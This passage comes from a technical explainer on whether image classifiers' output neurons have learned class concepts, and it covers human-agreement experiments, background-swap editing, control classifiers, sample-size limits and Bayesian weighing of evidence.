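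Guessing between two options would give 50% agreement. On images that targeted them, the four classifiers agreed with people's answers no more often than that, even when all ten people gave the same answer (45.3% to 54.5%) or when a participant was certain (48.0% to 52.6%). A measure that also accounted for confidence showed a weak positive match for the two convolutional networks and no statistically detectable match for the transformers.

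Among the 17 other classifiers, neither accuracy on photographs nor robustness predicted agreement with people. Feather and colleagues found similar results for metamers, so a network's robustness ranking appears to be a poor guide to how closely it matches people.

### Did the method force this result?

The classifiers do poorly partly because the images were built to make them disagree. The two targeted classifiers give opposite answers on every image, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. The average agreement over all four classifiers therefore has to be about 50%, whatever people answer.

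Each individual classifier's score is not fixed in advance. A classifier that classified as people do would have scored about 86% on the images that targeted it, and its opponents would have scored about 14% on those images. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants. For each classifier in turn, they used its outputs to set the probabilities with which simulated people chose each class, and adjusted the randomness until these people agreed with one another as often as the real participants did. They then repeated the analysis on the simulated answers. The classifier used to generate the answers scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images that targeted it. The method would therefore have detected a classifier that matched people, but none of the four did.

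Even with the simulation, 50% isn't an estimate of how often a classifier disagrees with people. Suppose two classifiers see 10,000 generated images, and each disagrees with people on a different 100 of them. Both agree with people 99% of the time, but a search that keeps only the 200 images on which the classifiers differ would give each a score of 50%. The experiment shows that every classifier sometimes disagrees with people, and that none is free of the failures its rivals have.

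The 17 classifiers that the search didn't target give a fairer comparison, and their scores were also well below the agreement between two people. These scores may still be somewhat low, because the classifiers were trained on the same kind of photographs by similar methods, and images that mislead one network often mislead others.

### Reconciling the two results

Robust networks can guide changes that shift people's judgements, yet they often disagree with people on controversial images. Both can happen if people and the network use the same features with different weights. Suppose people favour "lion" over "golden retriever" by $3s + t$, where $s$ is $+1$ for a lion's shape and $-1$ for a retriever's, and $t$ does the same for the coat, while the network favours "lion" by $s + 3t$.

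| Image | People's margin for "lion" | Network's margin for "lion" |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever's shape and coat | −4 | −4 |
| Lion's shape and coat | +4 | +4 |
| Retriever's shape, lion's coat | −2 | +2 |

When a retriever's shape and coat are changed into a lion's, as in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, both people and the network change their answer. A search for images on which they disagree would find the bottom row. This fits Reznik and colleagues' explanation that robust training controls the network's answer only close to the training photographs and has no direct influence on where the boundary between two classes lies further away.

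### How far the experiment reaches

Participants had to choose one of two classes even if the image looked like neither. A blue shape could make everyone prefer "container ship" to "lion" without anyone seeing a ship, much as shared colours made people agree with the labels of fooling images. The confidence ratings only partly address this problem, since a person can be certain which of two labels fits better and still not recognise the object. Offering "neither" as a third answer would help distinguish people who recognise the object from those who only think one label fits better.

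The results may not hold for classes that are more alike than these animals and vehicles. All the classifiers were robust to small changes limited separately at each pixel, whereas Gaziv and colleagues limited the total length of the change. The study used only one trained copy of each network, so some failures may be due to that copy and not to the network's design. It included no ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't show whether robust training improved agreement with people.

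### Agreement with people and class concepts

A neuron can agree with people without having a class concept. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. A network that ignored these traces might be less accurate but closer to how people recognise animals.

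Disagreement doesn't prove that a concept is missing either. Most people can't tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, so a neuron that distinguished them would often be right where people were wrong. Many controversial images have no true class, because a generator made them by mixing two classes. If ten people independently and confidently see a lion, the picture probably shows one, and a classifier that labels it "race car" has made a mistake. If they are guessing, there is little basis for calling the classifier's answer wrong.

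Like shape bias, nearly all these results describe whole classifiers, and the percentages that Reznik and colleagues published combine all eight classes. One network's lion neuron might respond to every image that people call a lion, while the neurons for other classes cause the errors. The team has released the images, the human answers and the classifiers' outputs, so a researcher could check this by comparing the lion logits for images that people called lions and images they didn't.

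## What combination of tests would justify the claim for a given neuron?

No test so far rules out every other explanation, so a convincing case for one output neuron needs several tests that rule out different ones. An image may be recognisable because of the generator that produced it. Even an image that the network processes like a photograph may show a cow when the neuron responds only to the grass.

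| Step | Rival explanation that it can remove |
|---|---|
| Write the predictions down first | The researchers fitted the claim to the results |
| Synthesise many images with several priors and starting points | The object is an accident of one search |
| Repeat the synthesis with a control classifier | The generator would have drawn the object anyway |
| Have people name the images without seeing the label | The caption made viewers see the object |
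| Edit photographs so that object and context vary separately | The neuron responds to the context |
| Test photographs from new sources and of rare types | The neuron responds only to typical or familiar members of the class |

Most of these steps have precedents, usually in separate studies. SAIA, the agent that Li and colleagues built, comes close to automating the editing step, but it doesn't use control classifiers or ask people to name images.

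Recent proposals for stricter standards are more general. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues give a checklist for papers that explain models: a precise objective, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of whether the explanation matches what the model does, a concrete use, and an evaluation with real users. One pitfall they list is "visualization as validation", treating a picture as proof of itself. They used a language model to screen 617 conference papers from 2023 and 2024, and only 11% included a user study. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four common families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. None meets all three criteria, but activation maximisation is not among the four.

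### Predictions before pictures

"The mower neuron has learned lawn mowers" is hard to refute because "learned" can mean almost anything. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) shows how to make a vague hypothesis strong by naming an intervention, predicting its result, and stating what a competing hypothesis predicts. For the mower neuron, one might predict that removing the mower from a photograph lowers the logit more than removing the grass does. If the neuron relies on grass instead, removing the grass should lower the logit more. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that inspecting pictures can work like a Rorschach test, in which researchers find what they already believe.

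The written plan should also fix any details that someone could adjust later: the trained copy of the network, the photographs, and what counts as a failure (for example, a mower logit below the highest rival logit). Such choices can change the conclusion. In a study of circuits (groups of connected neurons said to carry out a particular function), *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that conclusions flipped at a rate of 73% under defensible variations in the analysis. Standardising the most influential choice, the metric, lowered that rate by only 14 percentage points.

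*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, has a similar requirement. A report must state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the testers had registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

### Synthesis with controls

A smoothness penalty, MACO and a trained generator bias images in different ways, so an object that appears with all three is less likely to be a product of any one of them. The searches should start both from noise and from averages of different clusters of photographs, and the researchers should keep every image, not only the clearest.

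*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why controls are essential. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analyses did not correct for the number of comparisons, they found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions involved. The paper recommends running the same method on networks that can't contain the supposed mechanism. Using a network with random weights tests whether the finding depends on training at all, while randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained copy tests narrower questions.

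Researchers can make 20 control neurons by randomising only the mower neuron's weights, as in the earlier control, and score each neuron's images by how often viewers independently name the same object. If the mower neuron were no different from the controls, it would score higher than all 20 by chance one time in 21, or 4.8% of the time. Such a result would show that the trained weights contribute to the object's form, but not that the neuron responds more strongly to mowers than to grass, because a neuron that relies on grass could also pass the test.

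### Names without captions

Viewers should see the mower neuron's images mixed with images from other neurons and from the controls, and write down what they see before any list of options appears. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) instead showed participants pictures for a feature next to a description and three photographs of the class. This was suitable for judging whether the feature belonged to the object or to its background, but it couldn't have shown that people recognise the class unaided.

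The names people give are hypotheses about what excites the neuron. If many viewers write "lawn" and few write "lawn mower", the next test should be for grass. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. Checking only the images that excite the neuron most fails because they also fit descriptions that are too broad. If all of these images for the mower neuron show a mower on grass, "mower", "grass" and "garden" each fit perfectly. Testing on generated images favours descriptions that are too narrow. Correlation was among the five measures that passed the paper's checks. It compares the neuron's response with the presence of the described thing across a whole collection of images.

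But even correlation can't show whether the mower neuron has a class concept. In the invented mix of photographs used earlier, 21% show grass and 2% show a mower. The mower neuron, which gives grass three times the weight of a mower, has a correlation of 0.99 with grass and 0.21 with mowers. With the weights reversed, a mower adds three times as much to the logit as grass does, but the correlations are nearly equal, at 0.73 for grass and 0.75 for mowers, because grass is much more common. Oikarinen and colleagues also treated output neurons as examples whose correct description is already known, so they assumed the claim that a test of class concepts has to examine.

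### Object and context in a two-by-two table

Editing avoids the problem of unequal frequencies because the researcher decides how often each combination appears. The mower neuron's logit is $z = m + 3g$, where $m$ is 1 if the picture clearly shows a mower and $g$ is 1 if it is full of grass.

| Mower neuron's logit | No grass | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| No mower | 0 | 3 |
| Mower | 1 | 4 |

Adding a mower raises the "lawn mower" logit by 1, and adding grass raises it by 3, which contradicts the prediction for a neuron that has learned the class concept. If the highest rival logit is always 2, the network labels an empty lawn "lawn mower" and gives a mower on a workshop floor some other label.

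With the weights reversed, the top row would be 0 and 1 and the bottom row 3 and 4. The network would then apply the label "lawn mower" only to pictures that contain one. Grass would still add 1, so the neuron would not be fully independent of context, but it would have a class concept to a much higher degree.

All four cells are necessary. If a neuron's output depended only on the stronger of two pieces of evidence, like that of the "square" neuron in the earlier example, a mower could hide the effect of the grass behind it. Only the empty lawn would then show that the neuron responds to grass.

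*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a way to make such pictures, although its purpose is to train classifiers that ignore the background. One program marks the object's pixels and another replaces them with more background, which produces the empty lawn. The object can then be placed on a different background. People should check the results because generated backgrounds can contain unwanted objects, as *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) notes.

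Pasting can also change the response by itself. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, controlled for this by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings. Li excluded a classifier if its number of correct answers on 800 such pictures differed by more than 8 from its number on the originals. Of the 20 classifiers in the main comparison, only 14 passed this check on new photographs. For the mower neuron, suppose pasting always lowers the logit by 0.5. Moving the mower from its lawn to a workshop floor then lowers the logit from 4 to 0.5, so grass appears to add 3.5. A mower pasted back onto its own lawn gets 3.5, and comparing the workshop picture with this one shows that grass actually adds 3.

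Li combined eight kinds of object with eight kinds of background and compared each combination with the same objects on plain grey. On average across 20 classifiers, a building behind an aeroplane lowered accuracy by 51 percentage points, while clouds lowered it by 4. No background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. An average over all classes would hide this difference, so a claim about one neuron needs separate results for its class on each background. Li recorded only which of the eight labels the classifier chose, so the drop for aeroplanes may come partly from other output neurons that respond to buildings.

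The experiment also didn't include backgrounds without objects. Unedited photographs can fill this gap. Neuhaus and colleagues' *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) introduced a collection of such photographs, Spurious ImageNet, which includes fountains with a jet of water that classifiers label "fireboat". The researchers kept photographs that several classifiers had all misclassified, so the collection shows that these failures exist but not how common they are. A researcher testing a lawn-mower neuron should therefore collect photographs of empty lawns without first checking how the network classifies them.

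None of these edits shows whether the neuron responds to whole mowers or to wheels and handles. Testing that requires pictures in which a mower's parts lie scattered over a floor.

### New sources and rare types

Grass is an easy cue to guess, but there may be others. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) lists snow for shovels, wood for nails and dumpsters for garbage trucks. If researchers try many backgrounds and report the most damaging one, they will overestimate its effect, because the worst result in a long search is partly due to chance. Li addressed this by using 20 of 40 classifiers to choose the hardest pairing of objects and backgrounds, then testing it on the other 20. On the photographs used to choose it, the pairing lowered accuracy by 7.4 points compared with random pairings, but this difference was too uncertain to count as evidence once Li allowed for the search.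 On new photographs, the pairing lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 43.7%, which did count as evidence. A researcher studying the mower neuron should likewise find cues with one set of photographs and measure their effect with another.

The new photographs should come from sources not used for the training data and include ride-on mowers, robot mowers and old mowers without engines. This is the main test of variety, and the number of images limits what it can show.

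Suppose the neuron passes on 30 out of 30 independent images. If its true failure rate were 10%, the probability of seeing no failures would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, so we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 images without a failure.

The limit applies only to the distribution that the images come from. Suppose a generator puts 97% of its mowers on grass, and the neuron fails on all the rest. The failure rate is then only 3%, and 40% of samples of 30 images would contain no failure. The limit calculated from such a sample is correct for this generator, but it does not show how often the neuron fails on mowers in workshops, which may be much more common in photographs from other sources.

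Testing 30 images of each type solves this for the types the researcher has thought of. With six types and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for any one type is still about 10%, but it rises to about 15% if we want to be 95% confident about all six at once. The images also have to be independent. Thirty pictures made by pasting five mowers onto six backgrounds give little more information about the variety of mowers than five pictures do. In Li's experiment, each object appeared on eight backgrounds, so Li estimated the uncertainty by resampling the source photographs rather than the finished pictures.

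### How much each result should count

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a result:

$$\frac{P(\text{concept} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{concept})}{P(\text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{concept})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{shortcut})}$$

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks a neuron is equally likely to have learned a class concept or a shortcut. Synthesis produces recognisable images with probability 0.95 if the neuron has learned a class concept and 0.80 if it has learned a shortcut. Seeing recognisable images then raises the probability of a class concept from 50% to 54%. Suppose the neuron is then given a background-swap test, which it passes with probability 0.90 under a class concept and 0.20 under a shortcut. A pass raises the probability of a class concept from 54% to 84%, and a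 failure lowers it to 13%. Without the images, a pass would have raised it from 50% to 82%, so the images add very little.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the results are independent given each hypothesis. That is, once we know whether the neuron has a class concept or a shortcut, seeing the images doesn't help us predict the result of the swap. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, weak shortcuts made both recognisable images and a successful swap more likely.

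The same mistake is more serious with many synthesised images. A reader who counted 20 recognisable images as 20 independent results would raise the probability of a class concept to 97%. But if the generator makes either all or none of them recognisable, they amount to one result, and the probability should stay at 54%.

A neuron could also respond to parts of the object, rather than to a class concept or a shortcut. The next table gives each of these three hypotheses a starting probability of one third. The first three columns of numbers give invented probabilities for each result under each hypothesis. The last column gives the probability that the neuron has learned a class concept, given that result and those above it.

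| Result | If class concept | If parts of the object | If shortcut | Class concept afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable images | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Response survives a background swap | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 47% |
| Low response to scattered parts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 69% |

After the background swap, the probability that the neuron responds to parts is still 44%, almost as high as the probability that it has learned a class concept, because the swap doesn't distinguish the two. The test with scattered parts lowers that probability to 16%, but raises the probability of a shortcut from 9% to 15%, because a neuron that relies on grass also doesn't respond to loose wheels.

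A reader who disagrees with the numbers can replace them and see whether the conclusion changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests Bayesian methods for this kind of problem, because they retain several explanations when the evidence doesn't single one out. Tests on networks with planted cues could eventually replace some of the guesses with measured rates.

### Refuting the claim or narrowing it

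If empty lawns consistently got higher logits than mowers on other surfaces, that would refute the claim that the mower neuron has a class concept, because the response would not depend mainly on the object. The claim would also fail if removing the grass consistently lowered the logit more than removing the mower, provided that the pasted-back controls ruled out an effect of the editing. A single odd photograph wouldn't be enough, because the claim is about how closely the response follows class membership across many pictures.

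Other failures would narrow the claim. If the neuron responded to push mowers and ride-on mowers in any setting but not to robot mowers, it would have learned a smaller class than its label covers. A neuron that passed on photographs but failed on line drawings could still have a class concept for photographs. If it failed only on pictures from one new source, the researcher would have to find out how those pictures differed, such as in their lighting or by showing an unfamiliar type of mower.

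Unrecognisable synthesised images would neither support nor refute the claim, because they can differ greatly from what a neuron responds to in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues showed this by adding a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during activation maximisation. In one example, the resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for its preferred image produces a doughnut. The doughnut would be no reason to reject a claim about how the unit responds to photographs of feathers. When the researchers used such circuits to swap the synthesised images of all the output neurons, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

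Passing every step justifies the claim only for the neuron in that trained copy of the network. The mower neuron in a copy trained from a different random seed would need its own two-by-two table.
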